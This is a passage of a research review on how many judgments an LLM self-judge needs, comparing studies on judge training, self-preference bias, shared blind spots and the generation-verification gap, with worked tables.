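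The two training sets may also have differed in content. The 5,000 judgments come from all five rounds with GPT-4. If the 3,000 came from the first three rounds, the larger set also included judgments of responses from stronger versions of the model, whose remaining mistakes may have been subtler. This could have made the second self-judge more discerning. It could also have made the self-judge less suited to judging the original LLaMA2-chat-13b, which was its task. Only the first round's 1,000 judgments concern that model's responses, and the rest concern improved versions. Drawing both sets at random from all five rounds would have removed this ambiguity. The set's content clearly matters, since Xu and colleagues found that adding the Shepherd judgments made the self-judge worse.

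The totals of 3,000 and 5,000 also overstate how much the self-judges had to learn from, because the "perfect" judgments contain no explanation. If the first round's rate of 287 faulted responses per 1,000 held throughout, the smaller set would contain about 860 critiques and the larger about 1,400. The real numbers were probably lower, because the target model improved and should have given GPT-4 less to criticize. Repeating the experiment with a better target model would therefore take more than 5,000 judgments to get the same number of critiques.

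A training set made up mostly of "perfect" judgments can also teach a judge to be lenient. Xu and colleagues don't report either self-judge's accuracy on responses held back from training, so we don't know whether this happened. They say the self-judge's judgments were often inaccurate and "significantly inferior" to GPT-4's.

A single accuracy figure wouldn't have been enough, as two invented self-judges show. Suppose each evaluates the first round's 1,000 responses, with GPT-4's verdicts as the standard:

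| | Strict self-judge | Lenient self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed responses caught, of 287 | 172 | 100 |
| Good responses wrongly faulted, of 713 | 71 | 0 |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 81% | 81% |
| Youden index | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Critiques that fault a good response | 29% | 0% |

The strict self-judge has the better Youden index, but almost three in ten of its critiques would teach the target to avoid something good. The lenient one writes only justified critiques, but it passes 187 flawed responses as examples to imitate. Either might produce about half of GPT-4's gain. To improve, the strict judge needs to stop flagging faults that aren't there, and the lenient one needs to catch more of the real ones.

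Another team could run a better version of the experiment fairly cheaply, because Xu and colleagues have released the training data from all five rounds with GPT-4. The team could hold back 1,000 of those judgments as a test set, train self-judges on random sets of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 of the rest, and repeat each size several times. It could then count false acceptances and false rejections separately before training any target model.

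## How many judgments does a judge need?

The number of judgments a judge needs depends mostly on what it has to learn from them. A few hundred good examples can be enough for a model that already has most of the skill and only needs to learn a standard or a way of working. Learning to find mistakes it would otherwise miss usually takes far more, and sometimes more data makes a judge worse. Xu and colleagues used 5,000 judgments to train their better self-judge, which is in a range where results vary widely.

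### The newest learning curve

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fine-tuned four open models to choose the better of two responses. The labels came from 17 public datasets and included human preferences, AI preferences and answers set by a benchmark. The table gives the percentage of 11,765 held-out pairs on which each judge agreed with the label. "Reweighted" marks a second method that leaves the model unchanged and uses the labels only to decide how much each quality of a response counts.

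| Judge | Untrained | Fine-tuned on 4,352 pairs | Fine-tuned on 35,156 | Reweighted with 4,352 | Reweighted with 35,156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 65.70 | 72.94 | 67.78 | 69.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 66.43 | 73.50 | 70.80 | 71.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 70.96 | 75.65 | 72.46 | 74.29 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 64.81 | 68.48 | 70.16 | 72.04 |

Fine-tuning on 4,352 pairs left average accuracy almost unchanged (−0.08 points), while 35,156 pairs raised it by an average of 5.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the small drop for Qwen3.5-9B is indistinguishable from noise. The 2.1-point drop for Llama-4-Scout is probably real, although another training run might have given a different result.

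This doesn't show that 5,000 judgments are too few for a self-judge. Each label here records only which answer was preferred, whereas GPT-4's judgments also explained what was wrong. The 4,352 pairs also include only 256 from each dataset, and the datasets don't all use the same criteria for a better answer. Fine-tuning was tested with only two training set sizes, so we can't tell where between 4,352 and 35,156 pairs the improvement begins.

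### Why reweighting needs fewer labels

To reweight a judge, Cao and colleagues first had the untrained model compare the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The model considered one attribute at a time, with the responses in both orders. A logistic regression then combined the results:

Pr(A is better) = σ(*b* + **w** · **d**)

Here **d** lists which response has more of each attribute, **w** holds one weight per attribute, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The labels determine only **w** and *b*, which are fitted separately for each dataset.

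Suppose response A is more detailed and response B is more concise. An attribute counts as +1 if A has more of it and −1 if B does. With weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.3 for concision, the total is 0.5, and A wins with a probability of 0.62. If the labels come from people who like short answers, fitting might swap the two weights. The total would then be −0.5, and B would be more likely to win, although the attribute scores have not changed.

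With 4,352 labels, this method gave Qwen3.5-9B 60% of the gain it got from fine-tuning on eight times as many. On three of the four judges, reweighting with 544 labels beat fine-tuning on 4,352. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, accuracy mostly leveled off after 128 to 256 labels per dataset.

The likely reason is that a preference label doesn't identify what made the response better. If A is more accurate, longer and more polite than B, the label "A" is consistent with a judge that favors any of these qualities. Fine-tuning can adjust millions of the model's parameters, so it takes many labels to rule out the wrong settings. Reweighting sets only 88 numbers per dataset, and the model has already compared the responses. Cao and colleagues offer a similar account, but only as "one possible explanation", and they haven't tested it.

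There is evidence that judges often see the same things but value them differently. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

Reweighting takes a lot of computation, though, because comparing 87 attributes in both orders requires 174 model calls per pair. It also produces only a preference, without a critique, so a developer could use it to label pairs for DPO but not to provide the written judgments that CUT needs.

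More importantly, new weights can't correct a judge that misreads the response. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% about factual accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%. With all the training labels, reweighting raised Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with human preferences between summaries from 50.1% to 67.0%. But reweighting lowered its accuracy by 16.2 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize the correct answer to hard problems. Part of that drop may be overfitting, since JudgeBench supplied only 463 training labels for 87 weights. Still, labels can teach a judge what length of summary people prefer much more easily than they can teach it to check a proof.

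### What earlier judges needed

An older result suggests a minimum number of judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of many sizes on different amounts of data. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people, which made it affordable to produce 100,000 of them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

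Gao and colleagues also checked whether the small datasets had given the models too little training. Going through the same data four times made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially. The 2,000 figure probably doesn't apply to a self-judge, because a reward model has to learn a new kind of output, a numerical score, while a chat model can already write a verdict before any training as a judge.

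Later work trained judges that give their verdicts as text:

- **ALMA.** Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, set out to align a pretrained model with as little human labeling as possible. They collected responses to 2,000 prompts, two for each, and people scored each response from 0 to 10.
- **Con-J.** Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, had a model write several judgments of the same pair. They then trained it with DPO to favor judgments whose verdict matched the human label over those whose verdict didn't.
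- **Think-J.** Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, started with 707 preference pairs and had DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, write out the reasoning for each.

The table lists these alongside other judges. RewardBench is a public test in which the judge picks the better of two responses to requests involving chat, safety and reasoning. Scores on different tests aren't comparable. A dash means the source gives no score for the untrained model.

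| Judge | Starting model | Training labels | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-J, first stage (Huang and colleagues) | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 707 pairs with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 68.8 → 76.5, RewardBench |
| Think-J, first stage | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same 707 pairs | 77.4 → 80.0, RewardBench |
| ALMA (Yasunaga and colleagues) | Llama3 8B Base | 4,000 human scores | 49.2 → 66.9, RewardBench |
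| *JudgeProfile* (Cao and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 4,352 pairs from humans, AI and benchmarks | 66.7 → 66.4, own test |
| Think-J, complete | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9,832 pairs | 86.5 → 90.5, RewardBench |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Llama 3.1 70B | 20,000 synthetic pairs, no human labels | — → 90.0, RewardBench |
| *JudgeProfile* | Qwen3.5-9B | 35,156 pairs | 66.7 → 73.5, own test |
| SELF-JUDGE (Lee and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 43,835 human pairs | — → 68.3, own test |
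| Con-J, mathematics (Ye and colleagues) | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | About 50,000 human pairs | 63.4 → 85.0, own test |
| JudgeLM | A 33-billion-parameter model | 100,000 model-written judgments | — → 66.6, RewardBench |
| Con-J, creative writing | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | About 120,000 human pairs | 53.6 → 72.4, own test |

The figures for JudgeLM and Self-Taught Evaluators come from Huang and colleagues, who compared them with Think-J. Across these studies, the number of labels predicts the result poorly. JudgeLM was trained on ten times as many examples as the complete Think-J and scored 24 points lower. Much of that gap must come from the starting model, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scored 86.5% before Think-J's training.

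A judge can also do well on familiar material and fail elsewhere. JudgeLM scored 90.1% on RewardBench's chat questions but 39.7% on its reasoning questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Auto-J, another early judge that learned from GPT-4's critiques, scored 93.0% on chat and 50.5% on reasoning in tests by Ye and colleagues.

### What the model can already do

The judge in ALMA could distinguish between responses more finely than its scores showed. It gave whole-number scores, so two responses of different quality often both received a 9. Yasunaga and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives one response a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of an 8, the average is 8.7. For a response with a 90% chance of a 9 and a 10% chance of an 8, it is 8.9, so the judge can now rank two responses that would both have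 received a 9.

This change raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.9% to 84.6% without any new labels, about the same improvement as the 4,000 human scores had produced. Yasunaga and colleagues don't report how the untrained model performs with averaged scores, so we can't tell how much of the 84.6% depends on the human labels.

Letting a judge reason before its verdict can also bring out ability it already has. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested small "decision models", which give a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. One of them, Kev-4B, found the correct response in 66.6% of JudgeBench pairs, or 68.3% when it worked through a checklist. Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size, scored 65.6% when it had to answer at once and 84.0% when it could first reason for up to 4,000 tokens. Subramanian concludes that the small decision model was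 limited mainly by its lack of reasoning, not by its size. Reasoning was much slower, however, with a typical verdict taking 117 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B.

Before paying for thousands of labels, a developer should therefore test how well the target model judges when allowed to reason. But reasoning doesn't help every model. When Huang and colleagues asked the untrained Llama3-8B-Instruct to reason before judging, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. After training on the 707 worked examples, it reached 76.5%. The examples probably taught the model a way of checking responses that made better use of what it already knew, since they seem too few to have taught it much about what makes a response good.

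### Which examples, and whose labels

Huang and colleagues also found that clean labels mattered much more than difficult examples when they trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 pairs, always with written reasoning. Random pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous responses, left the model's accuracy almost unchanged at 68.3%. Random pairs from a carefully checked collection raised it to 75.4%. Using checked pairs that the model had previously misjudged raised it only slightly more, to 76.1%.

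A judge's measured accuracy also depends on who labeled its training data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 44,000 pairs labeled with human preferences and, separately, on about 57,000 pairs labeled with GPT-4's ratings. The first judge matched the human labels on 68.3% of test pairs, and the second matched GPT-4's on 80.5%. The two datasets differ in other ways, but one model's preferences are probably easier to predict than those of many people. Higher agreement with GPT-4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

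A judge can be useful for training even if it disagrees with people about a third of the time. One version of Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with people 67.8% of the time. It picked between the target model's own responses during training, and the target's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.3% to 44.9%.

The training examples should also resemble the judge's eventual task. Cao and colleagues found that longer responses tended to win in the Nectar dataset and to lose in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that learned from Nectar to favor length would make systematic mistakes on PPE Best-of-K. For a self-judge, the obvious source of examples is the target model's own responses, though these become less typical of its output as the model improves.

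None of these studies varied the share of fault-finding examples in a judge's training data. The evidence that too much praise does harm comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments on the target model, and it may not apply to judges in the same way. But the share does affect how many judgments a developer must collect to get enough fault-finding critiques. GPT-4 found fault with 287 of 1,000 responses in the first round, and at that rate 5,000 such critiques take about 17,400 judgments. If a better target model makes mistakes in only 100 of every 1,000 responses, they take 50,000 judgments. Con-J avoids this problem by comparing two responses and pairing a correct judgment of them with an incorrect one, so every training example contains a contrast.

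### Do written reasons help?

Lee and colleagues found that training their judge on GPT-4's reasons as well as its verdicts raised the judge's accuracy from 81.6% to 84.0%. The judge gives its verdict before its reason, so the gain can't have come from reasoning before answering, and learning to explain verdicts must have improved the verdicts.

Other results are mixed. Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same preference data, with and without reasoning. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 74.8% with reasoning and 54.6% without it, which was well below its score before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better without reasoning, scoring 83.5% compared with 79.8% with it.

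Training a judge on reasons as well as verdicts may help protect it from misleading data. Ye and colleagues rewrote their mathematics training pairs so that the better answer was always the wordier one, then tested the judges on ordinary pairs. When the better answer was shorter, a judge trained with reasons picked it 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for one trained on verdicts alone. Con-J's reasons came from the model itself, so they added no outside information about the answers.

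Labels that mark only the better response are a more serious problem for a self-judge that will write critiques, because they train the verdict directly and the reasons only indirectly. As Ye and colleagues increased the training data from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs of judgments, the reasons became more accurate but matched the verdict less often, according to ratings by GPT-4o.

In one of their examples, soldiers building a 2,000-meter line have averaged 350 meters a day for three days, and the task is to find how much they must build on each of the two remaining days. One answer gives 700 meters and the other gives 475, which is correct. Con-J chose 475, but its explanation called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate". This would count as a success in an accuracy test, but a target trained on such explanations would learn from praise for a wrong answer.

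### Imitation, and the judge that replaced 100 with 100

Xu and colleagues trained their self-judges to imitate GPT-4's judgments. Ye and colleagues tried a similar approach, training Con-J only to imitate its own correct judgments. Its accuracy in mathematics rose only from 63.4% to 64.2%, compared with 85.0% when it was also trained to avoid wrong judgments. Their explanation is that the same sentence can be right in one judgment and wrong in another. For example, "Answer 1 has logical errors" appears in many correct judgments, so a model can learn to write it without learning when it is true.

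This suggests that Xu and colleagues might have got more from their 5,000 judgments with a different training method. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4's critiques contained knowledge that LLaMA2-chat-13b lacked, while Con-J was imitating itself, so it had less to learn.

The same kind of empty imitation may explain a failure that Xu and colleagues describe. When they added the 1,317 judgments from Shepherd to their self-judge's training set, the judge got worse and wrote more illogical critiques, such as "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100." It had learned how a correction is worded but couldn't work out whether one was needed or what the right number was. If 100 was correct, such a critique may lead CUT to penalize a correct answer.

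Xu and colleagues suspect that Shepherd's mathematics and reasoning tasks were too hard for a 13-billion-parameter model, and that a larger model might handle them. That is plausible, but Shepherd also differed from the rest of the data because its judgments were about other models' responses, and GPT-4 hadn't written those judgments to Xu and colleagues' instructions. Adding only Shepherd's easier tasks, or having GPT-4 rewrite the judgments, would help separate these possible explanations.

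### What a few thousand labels can buy

ALMA provides the strongest evidence that a small amount of human data can be enough. Yasunaga and colleagues used 4,000 human scores to train the judge and 5,000 example responses to begin training the target model. Over ten rounds of further training on responses the judge selected, the target's rating from GPT-4o rose from 7.94 to 8.22 out of 10. Meta's aligned version of the same model, trained on millions of human annotations, scored 8.25.

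Saving labels required a lot of computing. In each round, the target models wrote 200 responses to each of 50,000 prompts, and the judge picked the best. The ten rounds produced 100 million responses and took about five days on 512 high-end processors. The judge's task was also easier than writing critiques, because it could misjudge many of the 200 responses and still pick a good one, and nobody had to learn from its reasons.

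Four thousand labels didn't make the judge reliable on difficult cases. On RewardBench, the final judge was right on 92.2% of the ordinary chat questions but only 53.7% of the hard ones, where the worse response is easy to mistake for the better one. Yasunaga and colleagues had also trained it on 20,000 of its own scores. This raised its accuracy on reasoning from 88.9% to 92.4%, but its accuracy on the hard chat questions fell from 55.0% to 53.7%. To improve on those questions, a developer would probably need outside labels for similar cases or a better model to start from.

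## How much worse are weak judges, and do models misjudge their own answers?

Very small models are poor judges, and some do no better than chance. For a self-judge, though, size may matter less than which model made the mistakes. Judges catch fewer mistakes when a stronger model makes them, so a fixed judge will probably catch fewer as its target improves. A judge copied from the target also tends to share the target's errors, and it will accept answers that follow from them. Many models favor their own answers too, but the size of this bias varies widely, and some models are biased against their own answers.

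### Accuracy by size

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, gave the same judging prompt to six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. In one test, the judges labeled 6,500 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen response A, response B or a tie. In the other, the judges' verdicts ranked 26 models by quality. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that this ranking matched the one from human votes exactly.

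| Judge size (parameters) | Agreement with people on single pairs | Rank correlation over 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 42% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 45% | 0.83 |
| 32 billion | 48% | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 50% | 0.88 |

Random guessing among three labels would agree with people about a third of the time, and the two smallest judges did barely better. Judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters couldn't beat a rule that always picks the longer response. No judge could get close to 100% agreement, because people often disagree with each other.

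The 3-billion-parameter judge ranked models about as well as the 7-billion one, although it was wrong about most individual pairs. Its errors largely canceled out over thousands of verdicts. A self-judge benefits less from this canceling, because each wrong verdict becomes a training example.

Newer judges also have a minimum useful size. Subramanian tested the decision model Kev in three sizes. The version with 0.8 billion parameters scored 54.0% on JudgeBench and 48.4% on LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice which response followed the instructions. Guessing scores 50% on both. Swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 68% of JudgeBench pairs. The 4-billion version scored 66.6% and 71.8%, and the 9-billion version scored only 0 to 3 points higher, depending on the test and how the question was asked. A model of that size can gain much more by reasoning before its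 verdict.

The 4-billion-parameter Kev's main weakness as a judge was not knowing the right answer. On RM-Bench, a test that varies how elaborate each response looks, it picked the correct response 87.6% of the time when that response was the more elaborate one, and 61.6% when the wrong response was. When given a short reference answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it scored 81.6% and 83.6%, so the preference for elaborate responses disappeared. The reference also raised its JudgeBench score to 88.0%. A judge that can't tell which response is correct seems to judge by appearance instead, and a self-judge will often have this problem on subjects the target model doesn't know.

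Small judges also fail in simpler ways. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare pairs of responses on five criteria in seven languages. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable verdict about a quarter of the time. When Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were usable, it picked whichever response came first, even after the order was swapped, in 45.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for GPT-5. Fine-tuning can probably fix the unusable verdicts easily, but whether it fixes the preference for the first response is less clear.

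### JudgeBench in 2025 and now

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test judges on the mistakes they find hardest to see. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. From these they made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o and many other strong models of the time were only slightly better than guessing at picking the correct answer.

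Current judges do far better. Subramanian reports 94.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. Tan and colleagues counted a judge as wrong if its verdict changed with the order of the answers, while Subramanian averaged over the two orders, but this can't account for most of the gap between their results.

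However, these judges are grading the mistakes of a much older model, GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 94.7% shows that it can find those mistakes, but is much weaker evidence of whether it can find its own.

### The same judge on stronger answers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's accuracy depends on the model it judges. Fifteen models attempted each of several thousand problems 64 times. The same models then judged samples of the solutions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones where possible. The judges wrote out their reasoning and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect", without seeing the right answer.

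On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't simply due to harder problems in one case. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, and it also held for knowledge questions and logical reasoning in ordinary language.

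Zhou and colleagues explain this by the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is consistent and the judge accepts it. An automated check of the solutions did find fewer surface errors as the models got stronger.

The judge and the stronger model in this example are both Qwen models, so they may share some misconceptions, which would make this drop unusually large. Shared training can't explain the whole trend, because judges from other families showed it too.

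Judges accepted most correct solutions from every model, so the damage comes mainly from accepting incorrect ones. The next table shows what happens if a developer keeps only the answers a judge accepts, assuming the judge accepts 95% of correct answers.

| Target's answers that are correct | Wrong answers the judge rejects | Youden index | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 0.63 | 75% |
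| 80% | 68% | 0.63 | 92% |
| 80% | 17% | 0.12 | 82% |

If the target model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, filtering is still worthwhile as long as the judge keeps catching 68% of mistakes, but it adds only 2 percentage points of accuracy if the judge catches 17%.

This evidence compares different models rather than one model at different stages of training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, makes the same reservation when it cites the drop from 0.68 to 0.17. It also mentions one case of more direct evidence, in which a reward model for individual reasoning steps lost accuracy as its target trained. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ from each other much more than a target model changes in one round, so a self-judge should lose far less per round than these figures suggest. Xu and colleagues ran only one round with their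 self-judge, too few to show any decline.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges wrongly reject more correct solutions as problems get harder, while their ability to spot wrong ones shows no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report false rejection rates of 0.6% for the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% for the hardest. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were judging. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

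This is a problem for a self-judge because the target has the most to learn from correct answers to hard problems, which are also the ones the judge is most likely to reject.

### Two ways to misjudge your own answer

A model can misjudge its own answer because it favors the way the answer is written, which researchers call self-preference. It can also misjudge the answer because it lacks the information to recognize that the answer is false, a blind spot that the judge shares with the model that wrote the answer.

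The target model in Xu and colleagues' example wrongly traced the name "Wyoming" to a Dakota word. A judge made from that model probably has the same blind spot and would accept the claim however it was worded. A judge with only self-preference might identify the correct origin but would rate an answer too highly for its familiar style. Rewriting the answer in another model's style should therefore reduce self-preference but not the blind spot.

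Counting how often a model picks its own answer does not reveal either effect, because a strong model may pick its own answer when that answer is better. Several studies from 2026 try to control for answer quality in different ways.

### How large is self-preference?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. For every answer, the bias is

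(average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the author's own judge)

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2. All the judges rank the same text, so writing good answers doesn't by itself raise a model's bias score.

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed some bias, from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each model preferred its own answer would have given quite different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also tended to rank it first, so its bias was a fairly ordinary 0.97 positions. Qwen3.8-27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons but was still slightly biased toward it.

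Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions, so the models seem to respond more to features of the text than to the author's identity. Ansari and colleagues point to earlier findings that judges overrate text they can easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own writing easily.

The comparison is with other AI judges because the physicians' review is incomplete. Part of the 1.22-position difference may therefore come from cases where a model was right about its own answer and the other judges were wrong.

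Models can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response, and two responses counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each model then chose between its own response and an equally good one, with each pair shown in both orders. The study measured bias as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own response both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

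LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favored their own responses, nine favored those of other models and three were close to neutral.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline counts each pair of outside responses in both directions, so on average it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. Subtracting it therefore corrects for indecision, but a model that writes long answers and prefers them would still appear to favor itself.

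A bias score near zero isn't always a good sign either. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of −0.001, but it chose its own response in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and its baseline was also 0.7%. Its verdict almost always changed when the responses switched order, so it had no stable preference to measure.

On some tasks a program can check whether a response is correct, so other models aren't needed as the standard. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used both programming problems with known tests and instructions such as "no commas". They measured how often a judge passed a response that had failed the program's check, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

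On the programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude models. It was indistinguishable from 1 for two Gemma models and Qwen3-235B. On the instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on the programs, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, which makes its high ratio less alarming.

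The bias is moderate when measured against human preferences. Mikhailov and colleagues looked at twelve pairs of a judge and a model from the same family. In nine, the judge favored the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B disfavored its own by 3.2. The bias was largest for naturalness and overall quality, and smallest for safety.

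Most of these experiments compare a model's answer with one from another source. That comparison matters for leaderboards, but a self-judge evaluates only the target model's responses. When preference training compares two of those responses, a bias toward the target's style helps both about equally and mostly cancels out. The bias may still favor whichever response is more typical of the target.

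When the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, as in Xu and colleagues' loop, its bias toward its own answers doesn't cancel out, and it may become too lenient. But Pombal and colleagues found in their tests that self-preference was clearly weaker when judges checked or scored one response at a time than when they compared two.

### Blind spots in one model and across models

A false belief does not cancel out in this way. JudgeBench gives a fairly clean example because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. As the judge, it could not favor itself over another model, and the answers were similar in style. It could still hardly tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Tan and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to see which of its answers is right. Other strong models struggled with the same pairs, so the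 questions were also hard in themselves.

Blind spots may also account for part of GPT-5's ratio of 20, since the ratio counts excess false acceptances whatever their cause. A model that misreads a programming problem writes a program that solves the wrong problem. If it misreads the problem the same way when judging, it will accept its own program, but the misreading won't generally make it more likely to accept other models' incorrect programs. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after they control for problem difficulty and judge quality, but those controls would not remove the effect of a misreading specific to one model.

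Different models make many of the same mistakes as judges. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the five best of their twelve judges using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.46 between the judges and 0.28 between the judges and people. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, while the overall error rate was 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed with each other but disagreed with the human annotator.

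Some of these shared errors may reflect taste or reluctance to call a tie rather than false beliefs. In 57% of the unanimous errors, the judges preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie. Also, only one annotator labeled each comparison, with a later review. Still, the overlap is large, and judges from the same model family agreed about as much as judges from different families (0.30 against 0.29). Gupta and Joshi cite a similar estimate that the verdicts of nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

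So a judge from another company also misses some of the target's mistakes. A copy of the target presumably misses more, although fine-tuning can correct the beliefs that come up in the judgments. If GPT-4 had flagged the mistake about the origin of "Wyoming" in one of its 5,000 judgments, the self-judge might have learned that fact, but it would not have learned the thousands of others that no judgment mentioned.

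A judge's written reasons tend to support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong, so asking for them doesn't expose the judge's blind spots. When Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only a judge's reasons for a wrong verdict, the readers could infer the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the correct one in 2%. A developer who reads a sample of a self-judge's critiques to see whether they make sense will therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

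### When is checking easier than answering?

Self-judging can help because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at checking answers than producing them. If the gap is positive, the model can recognize good answers that it produces only some of the time, and training on those should make it produce them more often.

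Zhou and colleagues measure something close to this. They sample many answers, keep the ones the judge accepts, and see how much the share of correct answers rises. For a problem that the target gets right with probability *p*, the expected gain is roughly

gain = *p*(1 − *p*) · *J* / *A*

where *J* is the judge's Youden index on that problem and *A* is the share of all answers it accepts. In the first row of the earlier table, *p* is 0.5, *J* is 0.63 and *A* is 0.635, which gives a gain of 25 points.

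The gain is positive whenever *J* is above zero, which means the judge is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. This is encouraging for self-judges, because the judge doesn't need to be accurate, or better than the target at anything else. But there is no gain on a problem that the target always gets wrong, because there are no correct answers to select.

Whether *J* is above zero depends a great deal on how the model goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues' examples show judges solving the problem again and comparing the results. Suppose a self-judge does only this, and accepts an answer if it matches its own new attempt:

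| How the model answers a problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over four wrong answers | 60% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Right 60% of the time, with one recurring wrong answer | 60% | 40% | 60% | 69% |
| Right 40% of the time, with one recurring wrong answer | 40% | 60% | 40% | 31% |

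Random mistakes are easy to filter out because the model rarely repeats them, but recurring mistakes are harder. When the model makes the same mistake more often than not, the judge accepts the wrong answer more often than the right one, *J* falls to −0.2, and filtering makes the model's examples worse.

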